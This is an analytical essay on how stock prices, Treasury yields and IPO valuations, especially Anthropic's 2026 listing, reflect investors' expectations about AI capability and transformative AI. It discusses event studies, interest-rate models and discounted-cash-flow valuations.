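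Share prices also respond to business news about AI. According to Terada, Apple's shares rose when it built OpenAI's technology into iOS, and Microsoft's rose when it did the same with Bing and Edge. These deals gave each company a way to sell the technology to its many customers, but they revealed nothing new about what the models could do.

A lack of reaction is just as hard to interpret, because prices respond only to surprises. Suppose a new ability would add $10 to the value of a share, and investors think there is a 90% chance that the next model will have it. The price already includes $9 of the gain, so it rises by only $1 if the model has the ability and falls by $9 if it doesn't. A flat price on release day may therefore mean that investors expected the advance or that they didn't notice it.

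Synopticon Research's *Do Benchmark Breakthroughs Actually Matter?* (2026) tried to test directly whether share prices respond to capability, using 392 occasions when a model set a new benchmark record. Google's shares gained 2.4% on average around its own records. OpenAI had no publicly traded shares, so the analysis used Microsoft's, which lost 1.3% on average around OpenAI's records. The analysis has a basic flaw, which shows in the results for four records set by Microsoft's own models. Their t-statistic is minus infinity, which is possible only if all four returns are identical, almost certainly because the records fell on the same day and the analysis counted that day's return four times.

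It also treated every record as good news, although investors may have expected many of them. A better test would use dated forecasts, such as Cotra's January forecast of time horizons, to check whether share prices moved most when a model beat the forecast by the widest margin.

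## What do bond prices reveal about investors' expectations?

Share prices reflect beliefs about which companies will profit from AI as well as beliefs about AI itself. US government bonds, or Treasuries, avoid part of this problem because they pay the same amount whichever companies profit. A bond's yield is the yearly return a buyer earns by holding it until it pays out, and it falls when the price rises. The price investors will pay today for a fixed sum in 30 years depends partly on how much they expect to need the money then. Long-term bond prices might therefore show whether investors expect transformative AI, meaning AI with a large and lasting effect on living standards or on human survival.

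### Why transformative AI should raise interest rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that the prospect of transformative AI would raise real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. They claim that such AI would either make people much richer or, if its goals conflicted with human values, kill everyone. An extra dollar is worth less to people once they are rich and nothing once they are dead, so people who expect either outcome have less reason to save and more reason to borrow. Less saving and more borrowing push real rates up. If bond investors understand this, a low long-term real rate means that they don't expect either outcome soon.

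To put numbers on the argument, consider someone choosing between spending a dollar now and lending it for a year. Lending pays 1 + r dollars, but only if the lender is still alive, and each of those dollars is worth less if the lender is richer by then. The person is indifferent when these effects balance, which gives approximately

r ≈ ρ + γg + p − ½γ²σ².

Here r is the yearly real interest rate, and ρ is impatience, the extra return people want just for waiting. g is expected growth in consumption, and γ measures how much people dislike having more in some years than in others. If γ is 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar to them, and if γ is 2, it cuts that value to a quarter. The yearly chance of extinction, p, adds directly to the rate. The last term accounts for uncertainty, and σ is the standard deviation of growth. Savings are worth much more in a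 bad year and only a little less in a good one, so people who are unsure about the future save more, which lowers the rate.

The table shows the real rate when impatience is 1%.

| Case | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of 2%, σ of 2% | 3.0% | 4.9% |
| The same, with a 1% yearly chance of extinction | 4.0% | 5.9% |
| Growth of 10%, σ of 2% | 11.0% | 20.9% |
| Growth of 10%, σ of 10% | 10.5% | 19.0% |

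Even a large increase in uncertainty offsets only a small part of the effect of 10% growth on the real rate. Chow and colleagues use a more extreme benchmark of 30% growth, which would raise the real rate to 31% if γ is 1.

Past data give some support to the growth half of the argument. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher long-term real rates have tended to come before faster growth. But the data go back only two to four decades, so the ten-year periods overlap heavily and provide few independent observations. Chow and colleagues also found that real rates tend to be higher when professional forecasters expect faster growth.

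Nobody has comparable data on how extinction risk affects saving, so the evidence comes from changes in individuals' life expectancy. In Malawi, for example, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their expected lives. Extinction risk might affect saving more strongly than individual risk does, because someone who expects to die may still save for children who will outlive them.

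The formula treats growth as a single quantity. Nicholas Decker objects in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) that growth can bring better or entirely new goods as well as more of the old ones. A household with three televisions has little use for a fourth, but if AI leads to a treatment that adds 20 healthy years to a person's life, people may want to save as much as they can to pay for it. An extra dollar could then be worth more in a richer future, and real rates might fall as transformative AI approaches.

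A comment on *AGI Cannot Be Predicted from Real Interest Rates* reasonably replies that new goods have historically slowed, but not reversed, the fall in the value of an extra dollar as people get richer. A low rate is therefore still evidence that most investors don't expect transformative AI soon, but weaker evidence than the formula suggests. The paper's objection also doesn't affect the extinction half of the argument, since people can't benefit from new goods after they die.

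### What low rates rule out

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made the argument in an online post, when the 30-year US real rate was about 1.6%. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or bond investors were badly wrong. Real rates have since risen. In a March interview, Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin put the 30-year rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years. EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026) gives the 10-year rate as 2.91% on 2 December. Both rates are far below the 11% in the table.

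Such rates are still compatible with a real chance of much faster growth. Suppose growth stays at 2% for 15 years and then may jump to 10% for the next 15. If γ is 1, the 30-year real rate is 3% when investors rule out the jump and 7% when they are certain of it. If they think the odds are even, the rate is about 4.4%. This is below the 5% midpoint because investors value a bond payment more if growth stays slow and they are poorer, so that outcome has more weight in the bond's price. If they see a one-in-five chance of the jump, the rate is about 3.5%, only half a percentage point above the rate without a jump.

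Halperin says that growth of 5% would be hard to detect from interest rates. Current rates are strong evidence that investors don't confidently expect explosive growth within a decade or two, but they provide little evidence about whether investors expect something less dramatic.

We can't attribute the recent rise in rates to hopes of AI-driven growth, because too many other things were pushing them up. Axios' *Big Tech's borrowing binge gives Treasury bonds competition* (2026) lists inflation, government debt, heavy borrowing by AI companies and doubts about the Federal Reserve's credibility. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, mainly blames government deficits. He notes that long-term yields hardly moved when AI shares fell in early November, although they should have dropped if AI investment had been holding them up. A single week is weak evidence, however.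 Even if AI borrowing explained the whole rise, that would mainly show that companies expect a return on their data centres, and households might still not expect to be much richer.

### Yields around model releases

Changes in yields around the release of a new AI model are easier to interpret, because news about deficits and inflation should not regularly arrive at the same time. Andrews and Farboodi's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025, updated July 2026) is an event study of these changes. It covers 30 release dates for major models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. It examines both ordinary Treasuries and inflation-protected ones, whose yields track the real interest rate fairly directly because their payments rise with consumer prices.

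By Chow and colleagues' reasoning, progress in AI should raise yields, but yields fell. For some maturities (the time until a bond pays out), the average drop was more than ten basis points, or 0.1 percentage points, and yields were still lower 30 trading days after the release. A ten-basis-point drop raises the price of a bond that makes a single payment in 30 years by about 3%.

Disappointment with the new models is a poor explanation for the falls in yields. Andrews and Farboodi tested it using forecasts from Metaculus, a website where people predict future events, including when the first general AI system will appear. The median forecast moved earlier around 17 of the releases and later around the other 13, measured over 15 trading days on either side. Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases that coincided with earlier forecasts. Around the other 13, the changes in yields were smaller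 and not statistically significant.

### Could the falls be chance?

Yields often move this much for other reasons. The 10-year Treasury yield fell nine basis points on 15 October 2026, according to *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields* (Yardeni, 2026). With only 30 release dates, a few such days could produce a misleading average.

Andrews and Farboodi therefore repeated their analysis 5,000 times, replacing the real release dates with the same number of random trading days in each year. If random dates rarely produce a change as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation. This assumes that release dates are effectively random within a year, which would be wrong if one developer's launch prompted a rival's. They also ran a test without that assumption, in which they kept the release dates fixed and shifted the history of yields forwards or backwards by up to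 199 trading days.

The table shows how likely a result at least as extreme as the one observed would be if releases had no effect on yields, after a correction for testing many bonds at once. The test with shifted yields leaves out releases after 7 July 2025 because it needs 199 trading days of data after each release.

| Test | Days on either side | All releases | Releases with earlier forecasts |
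|---|---|---|---|
| Random dates | 15 | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Random dates | 30 | 13.2% | 4.0% |
| Shifted yields | 15 | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Shifted yields | 30 | 15.0% | 12.0% |

Economists usually look for a figure below 5%. The evidence is fairly good for the shorter window, especially for releases that coincided with earlier forecasts, but weak for the claim that the falls last six weeks.

A significant result in only one group of releases doesn't prove that the groups differ. For a more direct test, Andrews and Farboodi ranked the releases by how far the forecast moved and by how far yields moved, then compared the rankings. Over the shorter window, the rankings had a correlation of about 0.5 for 10-year Treasuries, and a result that strong would occur by chance only 0.3% of the time. They found no reliable agreement over the longer window.

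Other news could still explain part of the result. OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released the first Claude on 14 March 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, and investors tend to buy Treasuries when banks fail. Leaving out any single date made little difference, but leaving out certain pairs or trios made the result statistically insignificant. However, the falls in long-term yields around the 17 releases stood out from those around Federal Reserve meetings, inflation reports and other scheduled events, which makes a coincidence of timing less likely.

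*Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates*, by the large bond investor PIMCO, used a simpler method and also found falls. It took the real interest rate that investors can lock in now for a five-year period starting in five years, and added up the rate's changes on 43 release days. The rate fell by about 100 basis points in total on those days, although it rose by about 100 over the whole period from January 2023. If the rate normally moves by about six basis points a day, chance would typically produce a total change of around 40 in either direction over 43 days, so a fall of 100 is hard to dismiss as chance.

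### Changes too large to take literally

In the formula, yields can fall because investors expect slower growth or see less risk of extinction. Andrews and Farboodi estimated how much each would have to change to explain the fall in real rates for periods starting ten years ahead, which averaged 0.098 percentage points per release. If γ is 2, expected yearly growth would have to fall by half as much, 0.049 points. Alternatively, the yearly chance of an extreme outcome would have to fall by 0.098 points. Extreme outcomes include both extinction and an economy so abundant that money no longer matters, because a bond payment would be worthless in either case.

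Over 30 releases, expected growth falls by a total of 1.47 percentage points, which would wipe out most of an ordinary growth rate of 2%. The yearly chance of an extreme outcome falls by 2.93 points, so investors would have had to start with a chance of at least 2.93% a year, or about 59% over 30 years. Neither seems a believable account of what bond investors thought, and Andrews and Farboodi treat the size of these falls as a reason to look for other explanations.

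A lower chance of extreme outcomes also can't explain all of the price changes. An ordinary Treasury and an inflation-protected one that pay out on the same day would both be worthless after human extinction, so a change in that risk alone would not change the ratio of their prices. But for long maturities, the ordinary bond became more expensive relative to the protected one.

Greater uncertainty about growth would also lower yields, but it should lower long-term yields more than short-term ones. If growth is one percentage point a year lower than expected, people are only slightly poorer after a year but much poorer after 30. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear sign that rates fell more at longer horizons, and concluded that uncertainty about growth played little part in the fall.

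### Open models move yields the other way

The four developers in this study keep the weights of their flagship models private. Björkegren studied 47 releases, 23 of them open-weight, and found that thirty-year yields fell by 13 to 18 basis points around closed releases and rose by 11 to 15 around open ones. When he combined all the releases, the effect was close to zero. The difference between the two groups is more certain than the rise around open releases, which in some tests he could not distinguish from the general trend in yields.

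Open models tend to be less capable, but neither a model's score nor its distance from the frontier consistently explained the difference. Björkegren also found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus forecast earlier and those that moved it later, which conflicts with Andrews and Farboodi's main result. The studies cover different models, which may explain some of the disagreement. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek, yields still fell around releases that moved the forecast earlier, but the result was less significant.

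Björkegren suggests that open models may raise interest rates because they let many more companies develop their own AI systems, and those companies borrow to do so. If he is right, yields depend on who can use a model as well as on what it can do. Yields could then rise after an open release and fall after a closed one, even if both models were equally large advances in capability.

### How good news could lower yields

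The simplest explanation for the falls is that faster progress in AI makes investors expect slower growth, for example because they think it will put people out of work faster than it creates new income. Yardeni similarly attributed the drop on 15 October 2026 to an AI scare that raised fears about growth. Two reports that day had shown higher inflation than expected, which would normally push yields up.

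Investors might also expect faster growth that mostly benefits other people. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes the abstract of a paper by Caleb Maresca, in whose model growth rises from 2% to 11% while the return on safe assets falls almost to zero. There, AI makes the owners of risky assets richer, but the people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds either miss out on those gains or see their wages lose value. They expect to be poorer, so they want to save more, which pushes down the return on safe bonds.

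Chow and colleagues anticipated this kind of objection and replied that the wealthy influence asset prices most. That is true of assets in general but may not be true of safe bonds if the wealthy mainly hold shares. The prediction also depends on the model. In Maresca's earlier *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), households compete to build up wealth before the technology arrives, and one-year interest rates rise to 10–16%.

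The economist Ricardo Caballero offers another explanation, in which AI makes rich households richer. They save a larger share of their money than other people do, so more money goes into bonds and yields fall. This requires large investment gains, but Andrews and Farboodi found no consistent rise in the S&P 500 or Nvidia's shares around the releases. The explanation could still be right, because those prices would not have included gains in the value of unlisted developers such as OpenAI.

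Faster growth could also make government debt safer. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, by Hanno Lustig, Kung and Paron, makes this case using Congressional Budget Office estimates. If productivity growth is 0.1 points a year lower for a decade, tax revenue falls by $572 billion but mandatory spending falls by only $43 billion. Faster growth has the opposite effect, leaving the government more money to repay its debts. They calculate that an extra 0.1 points of growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of government debt and, if investors fully priced it in, lower yields by about 70 basis points. At that rate, a ten-basis-point fall in yields would require only about 0.014 points of extra growth, which is far more believable than the changes the formula implies.

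If default had become less likely, the price of insurance against it should have fallen too, but Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern in that price around the releases. Investors may worry less about default than about the government letting inflation erode its debt. Less fear of inflation would explain the fall in yields on ordinary Treasuries, but not the fall in yields on inflation-protected ones. Yields therefore probably did not fall only because investors saw the debt as safer.

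PIMCO suggests that people save more because AI makes their jobs less secure. The evidence against greater uncertainty doesn't rule this out, because it concerns economy-wide growth. Someone can be confident that the economy will grow and still fear losing their job. PIMCO also estimates that about half the fall in long-term yields came from the term premium, the extra return investors demand for locking up their money. If the same is true of the releases Andrews and Farboodi studied, the formula overstates how much investors changed their minds about growth.

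### Early information, but about what?

Yields began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before the releases, so some information about new models may reach bond investors before the public can use them. Outside testers are one possible source, since several had early access. But METR had access to GPT-4.5 only seven days before its release, and testing on that schedule can't explain a fall that began so early. Rumours and leaks may explain the rest.

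A regulator or pension fund can't make much use of an early move in bond yields if it can't tell what the move means. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered "No" when it introduced the abstract of an earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's study, because lower yields implied slower growth or a smaller chance of extreme outcomes. Yields fell in both versions, but the 2026 version concludes that investors may take transformative AI seriously. It gives more weight to the fact that yields moved at all, and to explanations in which yields can fall while expected growth rises.

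Bond yields also can't measure the importance of a single model. Suppose yields typically move by 30 basis points over a month for reasons unrelated to AI. Detecting an average fall of 10 basis points at the usual confidence level would take about 36 independent releases. Andrews and Farboodi needed three years to collect 30 releases, and when they published their update, the newest model in it was seven months old.

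Andrews and Farboodi also had to rely on Metaculus to decide which releases were good news, and its questions have limits. By autumn 2023, forecasters on a different question had put the chance of human-level AI arriving before 2040 above 95%, which left almost no room for good news to raise it. That chance had risen by an average of 0.5 percentage points even around the 13 releases that Andrews and Farboodi classed as bad news, compared with 1.3 points around the other 17. An official who wanted to know whether a new model had surprised people would still learn more from the forecasts than from bond yields, because a shift to an earlier forecast date at least has a clear meaning.

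## What does poor measurement do to the valuation of an AI company?

On 19 November 2026 Anthropic became the first major AI laboratory to list its shares on a stock exchange, so investors no longer have to infer a frontier developer's prospects from chipmakers' shares or bond yields. But much of the company's value depended on models that did not exist yet, and estimates differed enormously. In October, when Anthropic was reportedly hoping for a valuation of $2 trillion, the research firm New Constructs thought it might be worth as little as $144 billion, according to Dina's *Research firm calls Anthropic the ‘most ridiculous IPO of 2026’* (2026).

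### Where capability enters

The standard way to value a company is discounted cash flow. An analyst forecasts the cash that will be left for the owners each year, after costs, taxes and investment, and converts each amount into today's money:

value = CF₁/(1 + r) + CF₂/(1 + r)² + CF₃/(1 + r)³ + …

Here CF₁ is next year's cash flow, CF₂ the following year's, and r the yearly return investors want for taking the risk. If r is 9.74%, $100 received in ten years is worth about $39 today.

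The formula doesn't include a capability score, but capability affects almost all of its inputs. A model that can do more kinds of work brings in more revenue. A developer can charge more for a model that rivals can't match, until they catch up. Better models may also cost more to train and run, and faster progress can make expensive chips obsolete early. If a model is dangerous enough, the developer may never be able to sell it. An advance in capability can raise some inputs and lower others.

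### What Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic's revenue grew from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Mawson's *Anthropic’s $2tn IPO bet divides analysts* (2026). It reached $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to 吕's *Anthropic更新招股书* (2026).

| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
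| Growth on the previous quarter | – | 144% | 47% |
| Operating profit or loss | −$1.67 billion | +$0.97 billion | −$0.57 billion |

The net loss for the first half was far larger, at $80.75 billion, but $72.39 billion of that came from revaluing convertible notes (loans that lenders can exchange for shares) and similar instruments. Such a charge uses no cash and grows when the company becomes more valuable, because the right to its shares is then worth more.

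Anthropic has become less dependent on a few large customers. Its five largest accounted for about 36% of revenue in the first quarter and 21% in the third, even though their spending rose from about $1.7 billion to $3.6 billion. No customer provided more than 10% of revenue over the nine months. New Constructs had warned about customer concentration, citing reports that two customers provided nearly a quarter of 2025 revenue, but that warning was largely out of date by the time the prospectus appeared.

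Having many customers doesn't guarantee that they will stay. *Anthropic’s IPO to Cast Long Shadow Over Private AI Stocks* (Davis, 2026) points out that customers can try a rival's new model and use Claude less without ending their contracts.

### Pricing and valuing

On 10 November Anthropic proposed to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. It eventually sold 980 million at $83, raising about $81 billion, the most any company has raised in a first share sale. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reports that the shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion. *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) reports the same closing price but a valuation almost half a trillion dollars lower.

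The two figures use different share counts. About 13 billion shares existed after the offering, but employees and others hold options and similar rights that could bring the total to about 18 billion, as Singh explains in *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?*. The larger count is usually better for judging whether a share is expensive, because the people who hold these rights will eventually receive part of the profits.

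Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, distinguishes between pricing a company, by applying the multiple that investors pay for similar companies, and valuing it, by forecasting its cash flows. In *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives* (2026), he recalls his argument that Anthropic and OpenAI would be priced, using measures such as run-rate revenue, which is revenue from a recent month or quarter scaled up to a full year.

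Dina's *Anthropic’s $2trn IPO is priced below what AI stocks already fetch* (2026) shows how investors can price an AI company by comparing it with others. Anthropic's last disclosed revenue run-rate was $47 billion, so a $2 trillion valuation would be about 43 times revenue. Companies that investors treated as beneficiaries of AI, such as Palantir, were trading at about 55 times revenue. At that multiple, Anthropic would be worth $2.6 trillion. The comparison includes no estimate of what Claude will be able to do in 2030, and any mistake in Palantir's price carries over to Anthropic's valuation.

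Pricing is practical for an investor who plans to sell next month, because that investor cares mostly about what others will pay then. But what others will pay can change quickly. Based on the larger share count, Anthropic's value fell by about $260 billion between the opening trade and the close, more than New Constructs' lowest estimate of the whole company's value.

### What separates the valuations

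Damodaran valued Anthropic at $1.48 trillion. That is about $82 a share across 18 billion shares, almost exactly the offer price. 金融界's *幼儿园小朋友”要冲万亿营收？* (2026) lists his main assumptions, including revenue of about $1 trillion in 2036 and a 9.74% return for investors. He also assumed that every $3 of extra yearly revenue would need $1 of investment.

New Constructs asked what would have to happen for the company to be worth $2 trillion. In June, the research firm PitchBook (2026) did a similar analysis for $965 billion, Anthropic's valuation in its last private funding round.

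| | Revenue | Profit margin | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damodaran | About $1 trillion in 2036 | 27.5% before tax | $1.48 trillion |
| PitchBook | $345–450 billion in 2030 | 40–50% gross | $965 billion |
| New Constructs, target valuation | $3.6 trillion in 2035 | 10% after tax | $2 trillion |
| New Constructs, lowest case | About $450 billion in 2035 | Rising to 20% after tax | $144 billion |

The $3.6 trillion revenue figure depends on the low margin. It looks absurd because it is about 1.4 times the current combined revenue of Microsoft, Apple, Alphabet, Amazon, Nvidia, Meta and Oracle. At Damodaran's margin of about 21% after a 25% tax, Anthropic could earn the same profit on about $1.7 trillion of revenue.

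New Constructs also has a middle case, in which revenue grows 36% a year from 2028 and the company is worth $1.1 trillion. That growth implies revenue of about $1.2 trillion in 2035, more than Damodaran expects in 2036. New Constructs' valuation must therefore be lower than Damodaran's because of differences in profits, investment or the discount rate.

The $144 billion case is hard to accept as it stands. In it, Anthropic earns $89 billion after tax in 2035. At an ordinary 15 times profit, the company would be worth about $1.3 trillion that year, or roughly $570 billion today at a 10% discount rate. Large losses before then could explain much of the gap between $570 billion and $144 billion. New Constructs put the 2025 operating margin at −175% and assumed it would take ten years to improve to 20%, but the margin in the first nine months of 2026 was already about −4%. The report came out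 on 6 October, before the prospectus, so its figures for Anthropic's finances were outdated.

These numbers depend on two assumptions about future capability. One is how much work models will do well enough for customers to pay for it. Suppose customers pay $20,000 a year for a model to do work that would cost them $100,000 if a person did it. Damodaran's $1 trillion would then pay for the work of 50 million people, and the lowest case for about 22 million. Epoch's staff found in November that no model met their standard on any of the tasks they tested, so even the lower figure requires much more progress, wider adoption or both.

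The other assumption is that the best model will still be worth paying extra for. New Constructs thinks it won't be, because customers can use open models instead, and concludes that Anthropic doesn't have "a viable business". Damodaran's margin requires customers to keep paying well above cost. A capability test in 2026 can't show whether either assumption is right, but it could show whether open models are falling further behind.

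Phalippou (2026), in *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?*, doubts that anyone can forecast the cash flows of a company whose main product is so new. He values Anthropic at less than $1 billion but offers no cash-flow model to support that figure. He is right that the inputs matter more than the mathematics, but that is a reason for a very wide range of values, not for choosing one at the bottom. Damodaran's range for 2036 revenue runs from $200 billion to $1.5 trillion.

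### When uncertainty raises a valuation

Not knowing how fast a company will grow can raise its expected revenue. Suppose growth is equally likely to be 20% or 60% a year for ten years. The last column starts from $35 billion, roughly Anthropic's revenue in the twelve months to September.

| Yearly growth | Revenue after ten years, as a multiple of today's | Starting from $35 billion |
|---|---|---|
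| 20% | 6.2 | $217 billion |
| 60% | 110 | $3.8 trillion |
| 20% or 60%, expected value | 58 | $2.0 trillion |
| 40% for certain | 29 | $1.0 trillion |

The average growth rate is 40% in both of the last two rows, but expected revenue is twice as high when growth is uncertain. Because growth compounds, ten years of faster growth add far more revenue in the good case than ten years of slower growth take away in the bad one.

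In the model Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi present in *Stock Valuation and Learning about Profitability* (2003), a company's market value relative to its book value is higher when investors are less sure of its average future profitability, and it tends to fall as they learn more. In 2006, Pástor and Veronesi used the same reasoning to argue that the very high prices of technology shares in the late 1990s were not necessarily a bubble.

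This could justify a high price for Anthropic, but only under conditions that may not hold. The uncertainty has to be about the long-run growth rate. If a coin toss each year set that year's growth at either 20% or 60%, good and bad years would mostly cancel out, and expected revenue after ten years would be 29 times today's, the same as if growth were certain to be 40% a year.

The gain also depends on investors not demanding a much higher return for bearing the risk. Raising the discount rate from 9.74% to about 17.7% would cancel the whole gain. Investors who hold many companies can ignore a risk that affects only one, but AI's success or failure to meet expectations could affect the entire market. In *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2009), Pástor and Veronesi argued that the risk of a new technology becomes harder to diversify as the technology spreads, which can push share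 prices down even when the technology succeeds.

The size of the market matters most for Anthropic. Growth of 60% leads to revenue of $3.8 trillion, far above the $1.5 trillion in Damodaran's best case. If revenue can't exceed $1.5 trillion, expected revenue is the average of that and the low case's $217 billion, or about $860 billion. Certain growth of 40% would give $1 trillion, so uncertainty lowers the valuation when the market limits revenue.

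Better measurement would not, on average, make AI shares cheaper. If a reliable test showed which growth rate was right, expected revenue would rise from 58 times today's level to 110 times or fall to 6.2 times. These outcomes are equally likely, so their average is still 58. Poor measurement delays this change. Meanwhile, an investor who pays a price based on 58 faces an even chance that the company will earn only about a ninth of the revenue the price assumed.

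### The value of a temporary lead

Rivals have the opposite effect. A developer can charge a premium only while nobody else offers a comparable model, so if rivals match it in six months instead of twelve, it earns that premium for half as long.

When a company's lead over its rivals is halved, its profit can fall by much more than half. Say a model cost $8 billion to develop and earns $1 billion for every month that rivals can't match it. With a twelve-month lead, it earns $12 billion and makes a $4 billion profit. With a six-month lead, it earns $6 billion and loses $2 billion. An investor who mistakes one lead for the other would therefore expect a profit instead of a loss, or the reverse.

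A blocked release takes away a larger share of the premium when the lead is short. If a regulator or a failed safety test holds up this model for three months while rivals keep working, the delay costs $3 billion, which is a quarter of the premium for a twelve-month lead and half of the premium for a six-month lead.

Anthropic added a related warning to its prospectus on 2 November. According to 吕, the company expected that a future model might soon reach the threshold in its safety policy for AI-driven acceleration, though it had not found that any existing model had done so. Faster research could extend Anthropic's lead, but crossing the threshold could also bring new safety requirements and delays. Shareholders can't judge for themselves which effect would be larger, partly because Anthropic redacted so much of METR's evidence on acceleration.

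Faster progress can also make a six-month lead more valuable to customers with long projects, because six months then amounts to a larger gap in capability.

But open models limit the premium. In *The short seller's argument nobody on the coming mega IPO roadshow wants*, Chakravorti (2026) estimates that they lower the price of running models by 30–50% a year. If a developer charges $10 for work that costs it $5, and the price falls 40% while the cost stays the same, its margin drops from 50% to 17%. If the cost also falls 40%, the margin stays at 50%, but the developer has to sell two thirds more work to keep the same revenue. A developer can therefore withstand falling prices if its costs fall and demand grows fast enough.

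PitchBook's analysis suggests that small changes in gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, have large effects on valuation. PitchBook estimated Anthropic's gross margin at about 44% in the second quarter, and calculated that the company's fair value would fall by 70–81% if the margin dropped below 35%. This is plausible because research and other overheads come out of the gross margin. If they take 30% of revenue, a fall in gross margin from 44% to 35% cuts what is left from 14% of revenue to 5%.

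### Paying for computers years ahead

Anthropic spent 58% of its third-quarter revenue on computing and has promised to buy much more. By 2 November it had about $895 billion in commitments for computing and infrastructure, and Singh puts the total at about $901 billion in the filing eight days later. Of the $895 billion, about $70 billion falls due in the twelve months to September 2027 and about $448 billion by the end of 2030. Roughly $214 billion can be cancelled in some circumstances, for example if a partner can't raise the money to build a data centre. Davis reports that most of the total is on fixed or minimum terms.

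Fixed commitments make the company's value much more sensitive to growth. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) calculates that next year's revenue will be about $82 billion if the third quarter's slowdown continues, or about $193 billion at the slowest of eight growth rates measured from the prospectus. The $70 billion in fixed commitments would take 85% of revenue in the slower case and 36% in the faster one, before Anthropic had paid its staff or bought more computing.

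Anthropic signed these contracts before anyone could test the models that will run on the machines. Ordering too little would also have been risky. Damodaran lists a shortage of computing power among the causes of the third-quarter slowdown, along with OpenAI's gains and cheaper open models. Mawson reports that AG Dillon, a firm that analyses private companies, told clients that "over-building is now the correct error to make". That advice makes sense if demand keeps growing quickly, but the extra capacity would be very costly if models stopped improving or customers found them too unreliable for long tasks.

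How long the equipment will stay useful is also uncertain. An operator might buy $60 billion of chips that bring in $25 billion a year and cost $10 billion a year to run. If the chips last six years, depreciation is $10 billion a year and the operator makes $5 billion a year. If better chips make them uncompetitive after three years, depreciation is $20 billion a year and the operator loses $5 billion a year. Rapid progress could shorten the chips' life, but strong demand could keep old chips in use for longer than their owners expected.

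Leasing changes who bears this loss. In *The AI Trade Deconstructed* (2026), Damodaran argues that the interests of data-centre builders, their suppliers and the developers who lease the buildings are starting to diverge. If the equipment is obsolete after three years, a developer with a six-year lease has to keep paying, but the owner bears the loss if the lease was only for three. Lenders may lose money too, because some cloud companies have used their chips as security for loans, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*. If a lender overestimates the life of a chip, the security may be worth less than the loan.

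### Why investors use run-rate revenue

With so much unknown, investors turn to run-rate revenue, which is current, measured in dollars, and comparable across companies. It also captures things that benchmarks miss. A customer who keeps paying has usually decided that the model's work is worth the price, even after allowing for its mistakes and the time spent checking for them. In some ways, thousands of customers judging a model on their own work test it better than a benchmark of 228 software tasks does.

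A fast-growing company's revenue multiple depends heavily on the period over which revenue is measured. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue gives a run-rate of about $68 billion, almost twice the $35 billion it took in over the previous twelve months. At Bhuiyan's valuation of $1.3 trillion, the company was trading at 19 times its run-rate and 37 times its twelve-month revenue. A company can also base its run-rate on a good month. If revenue in one month was 10% above the quarter's average, the run-rate based on that month would be about $75 billion.

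Different accounting rules make it difficult to compare developers. Anthropic counts the full amount that customers pay for Claude through cloud platforms, while OpenAI counts only what it keeps after paying Microsoft, according to INDmoney's *Anthropic IPO Watch*. If a customer pays $100 and the platform keeps $20, the first method records $100 in revenue and the second records $80, although the developer receives $80 either way.

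Run-rate revenue is also a lagging measure. September's sales reflect models already on sale, contracts signed earlier and the computing capacity Anthropic had available. An internal model adds nothing to them. A rival's better model may not affect them until customers have tested it and moved their work, and by then the lead that supported Anthropic's old valuation is gone.

Revenue can also slow while capability is improving. AG Dillon thinks Anthropic lost ground to OpenAI because it ran short of computing power, despite having the stronger model for much of 2025. An investor who used revenue to measure capability would have ranked the two companies' technology in the wrong order.

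### Do investors need capability scores at all?

There is a strong case that investors should not worry about poor capability measurement, because they need cash flows, and benchmark scores are at best weak evidence of those. Someone who had never heard of METR but had watched Anthropic's revenue grow more than tenfold in a year would have understood the most important fact about the company. Customers test the models themselves, and their spending appears in the accounts every quarter. Damodaran and New Constructs disagree mostly about prices, costs and market size, and a perfect capability test would leave much of that disagreement unresolved.

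Even short-term profit can depend on things unrelated to capability. In July, SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, forecast that Anthropic would make a profit of more than $1 billion in the third quarter. Anthropic reported an operating loss of $567 million, but that included about $2 billion in non-cash charges for a programme that matches donations. Without those charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The forecast was reasonable for the underlying business, and testing Claude's capabilities would not have made it more accurate.

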